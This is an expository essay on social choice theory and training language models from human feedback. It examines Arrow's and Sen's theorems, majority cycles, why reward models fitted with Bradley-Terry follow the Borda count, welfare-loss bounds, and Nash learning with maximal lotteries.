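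The published version by Krishna and Morgan (2015) proves this result only under certain conditions on how stakes, the burden of voting and the size of the electorate vary. The model also assumes that this burden is unrelated to what a person has at stake, an assumption that would fail if blind users found the ballot harder to fill in. The effect disappears when everyone has to vote, as annotators do when they must judge every comparison on their list.

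### Can we add up different people's utilities?

All of this assumes that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. Economists can measure the strength of one person's preferences by offering gambles. If Ruth is indifferent between getting a warning and tossing a coin for either a full answer or a refusal, the warning lies halfway between the other two on her scale. But multiplying all her utilities by ten would give her ten times the weight in the total without changing any of her choices, so we can't tell from her choices alone which scale to use. Arrow concluded that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, and Boutilier and colleagues, who rely on such comparisons, concede that the theory of gambles provides "little foundation" for them.

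The economist John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people make these comparisons all the time, as when someone gives up a bus seat to a passenger who needs it more. They imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and history. Harsanyi thought such judgments could be wrong but rested on ordinary evidence about how people react to things. He also proved that if individuals and society both rank gambles consistently, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, so setting them still requires comparing utilities between people.

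Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers each option is not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. We also need some comparison between people, but Sen argued that it can be rough. For example, we can say that the burning of Rome lowered the Romans' total welfare without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure in it against other people's suffering.

This reply works better for some votes than for others. In the opening example, B is the better choice unless one unit of utility for someone in the majority counts for more than 96 units for someone in the minority, and few people would defend that ratio. In the image description example, a ratio of just over 2.2 would reverse the verdict, so the verdict depends on a more precise comparison of people's utilities.

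Requiring everyone's utilities to sum to 1 is also a way of comparing welfare between people. It prevents a person with an extreme utility function from dominating the total, but it assigns the same utilities to someone who mildly likes B and gets nothing from A as to someone whose livelihood depends on B.

### Quadratic voting

Even limited information about how strongly voters prefer one option can reduce the loss. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, in the distance model with two options, the bound falls from 3 to about 1.41 if voters also say how many times further away one option is than the other. But voters can exaggerate when there is no penalty for doing so.

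Quadratic voting makes voters pay for their votes. Casting v votes on a question costs v² units of money or credit, so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. Suppose a voter with a stake of u believes that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by p. The expected benefit of v votes, minus their cost, is puv − v², which is greatest when v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, someone with twice the stake buys twice as many votes. In the opening example, the vote totals are then in the ratio 0.51 to 49, and B wins easily. *Voting Squared* (2015) proposes the method as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority, and argues that older remedies, such as supermajority rules and rights protected by judges, lead to problems like gridlock or corruption.

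The calculation holds only if everyone has the same p, and voters who think the result is close will buy more votes than others with the same stake. Collusion is another weakness. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each pay only 10 in total, which gives an advantage to organised groups and to anyone with multiple accounts. If votes cost money, the rich can also buy more of them for the same gain in welfare.

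Giving everyone an equal budget of credits to spread over several questions removes the advantage of wealth. Casella and Sanchez tested a simplified version of this with about half of their Californian participants, who could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. Of this group, 40% chose the single vote of weight 2, though based on the priorities they reported, only 24% should have.

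The researchers then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from these respondents. Majority voting achieved about 94% of the possible welfare gain over random decisions. Quadratic voting captured about two-thirds of the rest, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Total welfare fell in 36% of the cases where quadratic voting let a minority win at least one proposition.

Equal budgets also measure only how much each voter cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. Suppose a ballot covers ten features of an AI assistant and each voter has 100 credits. A user who depends on all ten can cast about three votes for each. A user who mildly dislikes one of them and has no view on the rest can cast ten votes against it.

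## Does Mishra's argument show that no AI can be aligned with everyone?

Every aggregation rule so far has had some weakness, so it is natural to ask whether a better rule could avoid them all. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that none can. The paper applies two theorems, one by Kenneth Arrow and one by Amartya Sen, to RLHF, and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The argument has six steps:

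1. Annotators are voters. Mishra assumes that they are representative of a model's users, so the argument does not depend on the common complaint that developers recruit an unusual group.
2. The options are possible exchanges between a user and the model. Each annotator can rank all of them consistently.
3. Training on the annotators' feedback amounts to an aggregation rule, which turns their rankings into one collective preference.
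4. A democratic rule treats all annotators equally.
5. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically.
6. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of more than one person. Mishra concludes that no model trained by RLHF can be aligned with everyone.

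Mishra therefore proposes that developers publish the voting rule they use and align models with the values of particular groups instead of trying to build one model for everybody.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn a preference profile into a collective ranking of all the options, possibly with ties. It has five conditions, the first of which Mishra leaves implicit:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
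- Transitivity: if the collective ranking puts option 1 at least as high as option 2, and option 2 at least as high as option 3, it puts option 1 at least as high as option 3.
- Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

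With at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five.

An example from Mishra's paper helps to show why. Annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| 45% | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 1 |
| 25% | Response 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 |

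A group of voters is decisive under a rule if the rule adopts every preference that the group's members share, whatever everyone else wants. If a rule meets the first four conditions, the whole electorate is decisive because of the Pareto condition. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people then contains a smaller decisive group.

The proof first shows that a group that can win on one pair of responses can win on every pair. Suppose the rule puts 1 above 2 whenever the group's members prefer 1 and everyone else prefers 2. Now suppose the members rank the responses 1, 2, 3, and everyone else puts 2 on top. The rule puts 1 above 2 because the group wins on that pair, and 2 above 3 because everyone prefers 2 to 3. By transitivity, it puts 1 above 3. Outsiders can rank 1 and 3 in either order, and by independence the result on that pair depends only on how people rank those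 two responses, so the group always wins on it. Repeating this step with other responses extends the result to every pair.

Suppose the 30% and the 45% in the table together form a decisive group. They all prefer 2 to 3, so the rule puts 2 above 3. If it also puts 1 above 3, the 30% have won against everyone else, because the other 70% prefer 3 to 1. If it does not, then 3 is at least level with 1, so 2 must be above 1, and the 45% have won against the other 55%. Either way, a smaller group has won on one pair with everyone else opposed. By independence, it would win again whenever people took the same sides, so it is decisive on every pair. We can keep splitting decisive groups this way until only one voter is left, who is a dictator.

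Mishra uses the table for a simpler purpose, to show that voting rules can disagree, but swaps the winners, giving response 1 as the winner under plurality rule and response 2 as the winner under majority rule. Response 2 wins under plurality rule, with 45% of the first choices. A runoff eliminates response 3, whose supporters move to response 1, and response 1 wins by 55% to 45%. The two rules still disagree, so the error does not affect Mishra's point. Mishra does not mention that the table also contains a majority cycle: 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

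### Does it follow that there is no unique democratic rule?

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions, so if democracy requires all of them, no rule is democratic. If democracy requires only some, the theorem does not settle whether one rule qualifies or many do. Mishra equates respecting democratic norms with treating every annotator equally, which many rules do, including plurality and the Borda count.

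The table is better evidence that there is no unique rule, since two reasonable rules pick different winners from the same rankings. It is also enough to support Mishra's first policy proposal, that developers state their rule in the model card, the document in which they describe a model. Two companies using different rules could train models that behave differently even if their annotators had identical preferences, so an auditor would need to know which rule each company had used. Mishra thinks the simplest solution would be for all developers to adopt the same rule, though it is not obvious how they would agree on one.

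Common voting rules avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up one of his conditions, usually independence. The Borda count, for example, can give two points for a first place and one for a second. In Mishra's table, response 2 then gets 120 points per 100 annotators, response 3 gets 95 and response 1 gets 85. But without response 3, response 1 would beat response 2 by 55 votes to 45, so the order of 1 and 2 depends on whether 3 is available. The Borda count meets Arrow's other four conditions.

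This dependence is a bigger problem for language models than for elections, because a model can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If 60 annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and 40 prefer answer 2, answer 1 wins the Borda count by 60 points to 40. If we then add a paraphrase of answer 2 that everyone ranks just below the original, answer 2 gets 140 points, answer 1 gets 120 and the paraphrase gets 40. Answer 2 now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives responses less weight when they have many near-duplicates, but somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity.

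Cardinal information, which captures how strongly people prefer one option to another, offers another way around the impossibility result. If different people's utilities are comparable, a rule that adds them up meets natural counterparts of all five conditions. Utilities are hard to measure, since a single comparison shows only which response someone prefers. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. The time annotators take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

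Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, question whether theorems about elections apply to RLHF without adjustment. An election has a fixed list of candidates, social choice theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them, and the aim is usually to choose a winner. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator compares only a few, and the aim is to train a reward model that can score responses nobody has judged.

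Dai and Fleisig therefore rewrite several of the standard conditions. Their version of unanimity covers people and responses that are not in the training data. If everyone in the population would prefer one response to another by more than a certain margin, the reward model should score it higher by more than that margin. They find no clear equivalent of the requirement that a majority's first choice win, because RLHF is not designed to pick a single winner.

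Arrow's theorem still applies to RLHF despite these differences. A procedure that uses a fixed selection of the annotators' comparisons still turns their full rankings into one ranking, though it ignores most of the information in them. RLHF can even violate the Pareto condition, which ordinary voting rules meet easily. A reward model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report proofs that this can make it score a response below one that every annotator likes less.

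The differences do affect which conditions are worth insisting on. Dai and Fleisig argue that the properties we should want from a voting rule depend on the decision, so they call it "naive" to read Arrow's theorem as proof that democracy cannot rely on direct input from the public.

### How common are majority cycles?

If majorities never cycled, Arrow's theorem would matter much less. Ties aside, a ranking based on head-to-head majority votes meets the Pareto, independence and no-dictator conditions, and is transitive whenever there is no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the corresponding result for reward models, which is that scores agreeing with every majority preference exist if and only if there is no cycle.

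In theory, cycles should be common. If three annotators rank three responses and every ranking is equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles contain a cycle, or about 5.6%. For larger groups, Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings contain a cycle. They also proved that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

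A cycle among some of the responses may do no harm if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. But in the same model, the chance that one exists approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves that chance.

These proofs assume that annotators' rankings are independent random draws and that no response is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as any other. Real annotators agree more than these assumptions imply. Almost everyone prefers a relevant answer to gibberish, for example, and such shared judgments make cycles less likely.

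Real elections rarely produce cycles. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections in their data. In one exception, a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, the three leading candidates beat one another in a circle, by 225, 73 and 15 votes.

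Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner less often in online polls, in only 74% of 22,309, though some of the others may have had ties instead of cycles. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, whereas the American elections averaged five candidates and about 71,000 voters. RLHF is more like the polls, since a model can generate many responses and only a few annotators judge any given one.

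There is little direct evidence about AI. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of different models. GPT-4 beat every other model in the sample, although the votes did not fit a consistent ranking of all of them. That result covers many prompts, and a model can be the overall favourite even if majorities cycle on particular prompts. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a widely used knowledge test for AI models, but it treats measures of performance, such as accuracy and running time, as the voters. Neither paper measures how often majorities of annotators cycle over responses to the same prompt. Ordinary training data would seldom reveal such cycles, because each annotator sees so few pairs.

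Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed reward model does not remove the problem. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which two-thirds of annotators prefer each one to the next. A crude reward model that cannot tell two of the responses apart gives them the same score, even though two-thirds of annotators prefer one to the other. A finer model can tell all three apart, but it must rank them, and any ranking contradicts at least one majority.

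Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of AI conversations. As the reward models drew finer distinctions, they lost less information, but forcing the preferences onto a single scale caused more error. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The tests do not show how much of the single-scale error comes from cycles, because it also arises when majorities are consistent but their sizes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

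When a cycle does occur, a developer has to overrule some majority or, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes, let the model choose at random with suitable probabilities.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen's theorem, which he published in 1970, is about decisions that should belong to one person. If you want pink walls, Sen wrote, society should let you have them even if most people would rather see them white. The theorem concerns rules that select at least one option from any set of rankings, and it has three conditions:

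- Universal domain, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Pareto: the rule never selects an option if everyone prefers some other option to it.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a protected choice between two options. If the person prefers one of the two, the rule does not select the other.

No rule meets all three. In Sen's example, a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* can be read by Prude, by Lewd, or by nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

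| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude should decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers nobody, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd should decide whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, which rules out leaving it unread. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition rules out the only remaining option, Lewd reading it.

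The same kind of conflict can arise when the protected choices have no option in common. Suppose one person decides between options 1 and 2 and ranks the four options 4, 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, while another decides between 3 and 4 and ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. The first person's choice rules out 2, and the second person's rules out 4. Both people prefer 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, so the Pareto condition rules out 1 and 3, leaving no option.

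Mishra adapts Sen's case to RLHF, but changes it in a way that removes the contradiction. Two annotators, A and B, consider three outputs about a political party:

- Output 1: the party is fascist.
- Output 2: the party is not fascist.
- Output 3: the party has a complicated agenda and fits neither description.

A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respect for individual preferences puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this is inconsistent with the Pareto condition. But the two judgments are consistent with each other, and together they rank output 2 first, output 3 second and output 1 last. Output 2 respects both protected choices. A likes it least, but B likes it best, so choosing it does not go against any unanimous preference.

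The conflict returns if B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, as Lewd would. A's choice between outputs 1 and 3 then rules out output 1, B's choice between outputs 2 and 3 rules out output 3, and output 2 is ruled out because both annotators prefer output 1 to it. B would have to consider the party fascist but prefer even a flat denial to an evasive answer. Mistakes in an illustration do not affect the theorem, but it is harder to see why either choice should be private. If a model gives everyone the same description of a political party, that description is not one person's business in the way that the colour of their bedroom is.

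### Is every user bound to be dissatisfied?

Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that any AI system built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". The theorem does not support this, because it shows only that every rule must break one of the conditions for at least one preference profile, which may not be the profile a developer faces. In Mishra's version of the party example, no conflict arises.

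Even when there is a conflict, a developer may be able to respect everybody's private choices by giving up the Pareto condition. In Sen's example, this would mean letting Lewd read the book, although both men would rather Prude read it. That loss seems acceptable, since each man's preference depends on wanting to control what the other reads. This is one reason to treat rights as limits on what a vote may decide. Adding up utilities would not avoid the choice, because a rule that maximises total utility always meets the Pareto condition and so must sometimes override somebody's protected choice.

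An AI company can often avoid such conflicts by letting a model behave differently for different users. In one of Mishra's examples, a user in a classroom does not want to encounter language they consider racist. The company could let each user control this with a setting. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that developers can personalise from judgments that must affect all users. The way a model explains a maths problem seems to be such a preference, while the way it discusses a conspiracy theory may need to be the same for everyone.

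Mishra's proposal to align models with particular groups is a partial form of personalisation. It helps if the members of a group agree with one another more than the public does. But Arrow's theorem applies to as few as two voters and three options, and Sen's to as few as two people, so a small group can have the same conflicts as a large one. A model that suits its own users may also harm others, for example by helping spammers write spam.

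A simpler argument gets closer to Mishra's conclusion without using either theorem. In *Mission Impossible*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) suppose that each group in society considers some responses morally acceptable and others unacceptable. They call a model universally aligned if every response it might give is acceptable to all groups. They conclude that no single model can be universally aligned when groups disagree, provided that it must give answers that at least one group accepts.

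The assumption of disagreement, as stated, is too weak to support the conclusion. It requires only that two groups disagree about one response, and both may accept another. In the painkiller example, one group might object to a full answer and another to a refusal, while both accept a warning. The conclusion does hold if no response is acceptable to both groups. For example, some people think a model must tell a terminally ill adult how to arrange a legal assisted death, and others think it must refuse. A single model that treats all users alike cannot satisfy both groups on that question, however its developer combines their preferences.

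Habib and colleagues also argue that combining preferences can produce a model that is misaligned with every group. Suppose each of four groups accepts only its own preferred response, and the model gives the four responses equally often. Each group then finds three-quarters of the model's answers unacceptable. They derive the even split from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about strategic voting and does not imply an even split. If the model always gave one group's response, at least that group would be fully satisfied.

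In a less strict version, each group gives its own response a value of 1 and every other response a lower value, ε. With N groups and an even split, the average value for each group is

ε + (1 − ε)/N.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a group is satisfied if the average reaches 0.5. Two groups would each get 0.6 and be satisfied, but three groups would each get only 0.47, so none would be satisfied. This is a drawback of giving every group an equal share of the answers, but other ways of combining preferences don't necessarily have it.

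Habib and colleagues recommend asking annotators which responses they could accept and which they would veto, as well as which of two they prefer. That would be useful whether or not universal alignment is possible. Someone who prefers a warning to a refusal may accept both or neither, so a developer who looks only at comparisons could miss an answer that everyone would tolerate.

Arrow's and Sen's theorems are about whether a rule can combine people's rankings under certain conditions. Neither includes a measure of how good the options are, so neither implies that a majority's choice is bad. For example, bad medical advice can be a Condorcet winner, and majorities can cycle over three equally good soup recipes.

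## What voting rule does training on human feedback apply, and how much welfare can it lose?

To find out which voting rule a developer applies by fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons, we have to look at how the fit works. For each comparison in which an annotator preferred response y to response z, the standard Bradley-Terry method adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

and the developer looks for the scores that make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred one leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two. When annotators agree about a pair, a wider lead always reduces the total. When they disagree, some of them add to the penalty whichever response leads, and the fitted scores are a compromise.

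### Why the scores follow the Borda count

A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the candidate pool. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score, the scores with the smallest total penalty rank the responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this theorem to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF.

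The proof is short. If we raise the score of one response slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to the gap between the win rate that the scores predict for that response and the win rate it really has. At the minimum, this gap must be zero for every response, so

Borda score of y = average over all candidates z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

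Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, and we leave out comparisons of a response with itself, the results are:

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0.31 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.62 |
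| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −0.93 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A. If the original model gave the three responses equally often, the stronger of the two pushes described in the first section would make it give B about 95% of the time.

This isn't obviously a fault. B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of annotators put A last, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. Critics object that this gives bland responses an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like B least, B's Borda score would fall to 40%, A's would stay at 60%, and A would win.

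A real reward model only approximates the Borda count, because the developer has few comparisons for any one prompt and the model must score all responses with one set of parameters.

### When the majority's answer replaces the votes

Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent systems commonly reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's answer before the fit. If a developer does this in the example, the 60% who prefer A to B count as 100%. A wins all its comparisons, B wins half and C wins none, so A now has the highest score. The scores rank the responses by how many head-to-head contests each one wins, which is the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because it wins every contest.

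Two developers with the same annotators could therefore train one model to give A and another to give B, just because one of them cleaned the data first. Cleaning also removes the margins, so a 51 to 49 split over a medical claim and a 99 to 1 split both appear as unanimous in the training data. A developer who keeps the raw votes can at least see that the claim is disputed.

When every label on a pair favors the same option, widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the penalty, so the fit may have no finite solution. A small extra penalty on large scores fixes this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the Borda theorem with this extra penalty included.

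### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is the obvious example, since developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. Hidden context also includes passing influences on a person's judgment and the instructions annotators followed. In one dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a reward model is fitted to both sets, its inputs don't include which standard the annotator used.

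Their main example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses are more helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives lower scores to responses that mention it. The chatbot becomes slightly more convenient for most students and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college. Like the blind users who need image descriptions, these students have far more at stake than the people who outvote them.

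Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores still rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the utility of every response, independently for each one. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because income has a large effect on the value of one response and little effect on the others.

They also show that if each person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the Borda count gives too little weight to very high and very low values. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

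The proposed remedy starts by having the reward model estimate a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something outside the text is affecting people's judgments. On Anthropic's data, one version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the text when it used only the helpfulness judgments, 77% when it used only the harmlessness judgments, and 53% when it used both. A developer could use wide ranges to find the responses on which annotators disagree, but would still have to find out who disagrees and how much they stand to lose.

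### The same votes from different populations

The example with A, B and C shows why a better fit can't solve this. Suppose the 60% get a utility of 1 from A, 0.1 from B and 0 from C, while the 40% get 0.2 from B, 0.1 from C and 0 from A. A's average utility is 0.60 and B's is 0.14. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average, yet the reward model still ranks B first. Now suppose the 60% get 0.9 from B and the 40% get 1 from it, with everything else unchanged. Everyone's ranking stays the same, but B's average rises to 0.94, so B is now better than A.

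Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method of turning comparisons into scores gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons.

That proof assumes that people always choose the response they like better. Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

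probability of choosing y over y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(y) − u(y′))).

Here u is the person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β, which Gölz and colleagues call the temperature, measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, a person who prefers y by 0.1 chooses it 62% of the time, and one who prefers it by 0.4 chooses it 88% of the time. If one person could answer the same question many times independently, we could infer how strong their preference is from how often they chose each option.

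But usually many people answer once each, and the pooled frequencies can mislead. Take two populations at β = 5:

- In the first, 60% of people get 0.4 from y and nothing from y′, while 40% get 1 from y′ and nothing from y. Response y wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 53% of comparisons. Its average utility is 0.24, against 0.40 for y′.
- In the second, everyone prefers y by 0.025. Response y again wins about 53% of comparisons, and this time it is the better response.

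A developer who sees only the 53% can't tell which population produced it, because the curve flattens as preferences get stronger. When a preference grows from 0.4 to 1, the chance of choosing the preferred response rises only from 88% to 99%, so the extra 0.6 barely affects the vote. If the curve were a straight line, the developer could tell from the pooled votes which response had the higher average utility.

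### How much can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the lost welfare with a version of distortion suited to AI training. They divide the average utility that a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's utilities by the average utility that a given method achieves from unlimited comparisons, and take the worst case. In their model, people's utilities may differ completely, but everyone has the same β.

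Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. For large β, this is about half the temperature. Their proof constructs a population whose votes contain no information at all. At β = 5, for example, suppose 2.5% of people get 1 from a special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 97.5% get nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The few people with strong preferences almost exactly balance the many with weak ones, so every comparison is an even split. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 and the rest have about 0.01, but a developer can find it only by luck.

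If the developer applies no penalty for drifting from the original model, training eventually puts everything on the Borda winner. The worst-case loss of RLHF is then at least about the full temperature when β is large, or about twice the unavoidable loss. It is never more than the square of the formula above:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
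|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

None of these limits depends on the number of responses. The classical distortion of rules that pick a single winner from rankings, however, grows with the square of that number. Small random errors in people's choices help because they make weak preferences look weaker than strong ones.

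RLHF can do much worse when the developer keeps the model close to the original, as developers normally do. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, a, b and c. Most people get a utility of 1 from c, 1/β from a and 0 from b. A tiny minority get 1 from b and 0 from a and c. Response c appears in almost all the comparisons, but the original model hardly ever produces it, so in practice training can only shift the model between a and b.

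Responses a and b both lose to c nearly every time, and their scores depend on how often they win. At β = 5, with a minority of 3% of the population, b beats c in 3.6% of comparisons, thanks to the minority, and a beats c in 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores b higher than a, and training favours b, although a's average utility is about six and a half times as high. At β = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to produce the same ranking, and a's average utility is about 500 times b's. The possible loss grows exponentially with the temperature β.

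The welfare loss can be unlimited if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. It ranks models using the same kind of fit, so the choice of pairs could affect which model comes first.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The method with the best possible guarantee uses an older idea called a maximal lottery. In the majority cycle from Mishra's paper, response 1 beats response 2 by 10 percentage points, response 2 beats response 3 by 50, and response 3 beats response 1 by 40.

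A maximal lottery is a random mix of responses that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game. Each player picks a response, and the player whose response more annotators prefer wins the margin from the other. Each response loses to one of the others, so a player who always picks the same one is easy to beat. Here the maximal lottery picks response 1 with probability 50%, response 2 with probability 40% and response 3 with probability 10%. An opponent who always picks response 1 gains 10 points against response 2 in 40% of games and loses 40 points to response 3 in 10% of them, for an average gain of zero. Always picking response 2 or always picking response 3 also averages zero.

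Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to a language model:

1. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts what share of people would prefer the first.
2. The language model answers prompts, and so does an opponent built from its own earlier versions.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that the preference model favours its answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
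4. The process repeats, moving towards a point where neither side could do better by changing its answers. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

The method can represent a majority cycle because the developer never has to put all responses on a single scale. With a single set of scores, matching the two-to-one votes in the cycle that Dong and colleagues describe would require each response to score 0.69 points more than the next, all the way round the cycle, which is impossible.

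The guarantee follows from the equilibrium. No alternative beats the mix on average, so the mix wins at least half its comparisons with the best response. The probability curve is steepest in the middle, with a slope of β/4. Let ℓ be the average slope, divided by β, between a utility difference of 0 and a difference of 1. For any two responses x and y, the share of people who choose x can exceed one half by at most

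β × (¼ × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y).

If x is the mix and y is the best response, the expression cannot be negative, because the mix wins at least half the time. The best response can therefore be at most 1/(4ℓ) times as good as the mix, which equals the unavoidable loss above. The argument also works when the developer limits how far the model may move, if we compare it with the best model within the same limit. RLHF has no such guarantee, because a Borda winner may lose to the best response head to head.

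As a practical example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people choose the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons. β is then about 4.6, and the guarantee is that the best achievable model is at most about 2.34 times as good on average as the one Nash learning produces. They call this "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

Nash learning still gives a majority what it wants, because the maximal lottery puts all its weight on the Condorcet winner when there is one. In the earlier example at β = 5, Nash learning would choose y, which wins 53% of the comparisons, and average utility would be 0.24 instead of 0.40. That ratio of 1.67 is well within the guarantee of 2.53, but the 40% who care most get nothing.

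### Worst cases and typical cases

All these bounds describe populations that researchers built to make a method fail. The exponential loss, for example, depends on a response that dominates the comparisons but that the model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare responses that the original model typically produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, focuses on this mismatch between the training data and the model's own output, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

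In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give some evidence on how large the losses are with real preferences. They treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated a single comparison for each person in the training data, and measured how well the resulting choice of coffees suited six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

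With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have been 28% better for its members. Serving all four coffees equally often gave a lower distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups.

Brodkey and colleagues' own method reduced the figure to 1.08 by serving people different mixes depending on their groups. As the number of comparisons grows, the method approaches the best possible worst-case guarantee for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. But the developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. A college adviser built this way would help low-income students only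 if the developer had listed them as a group and the system had access to a student's family income.

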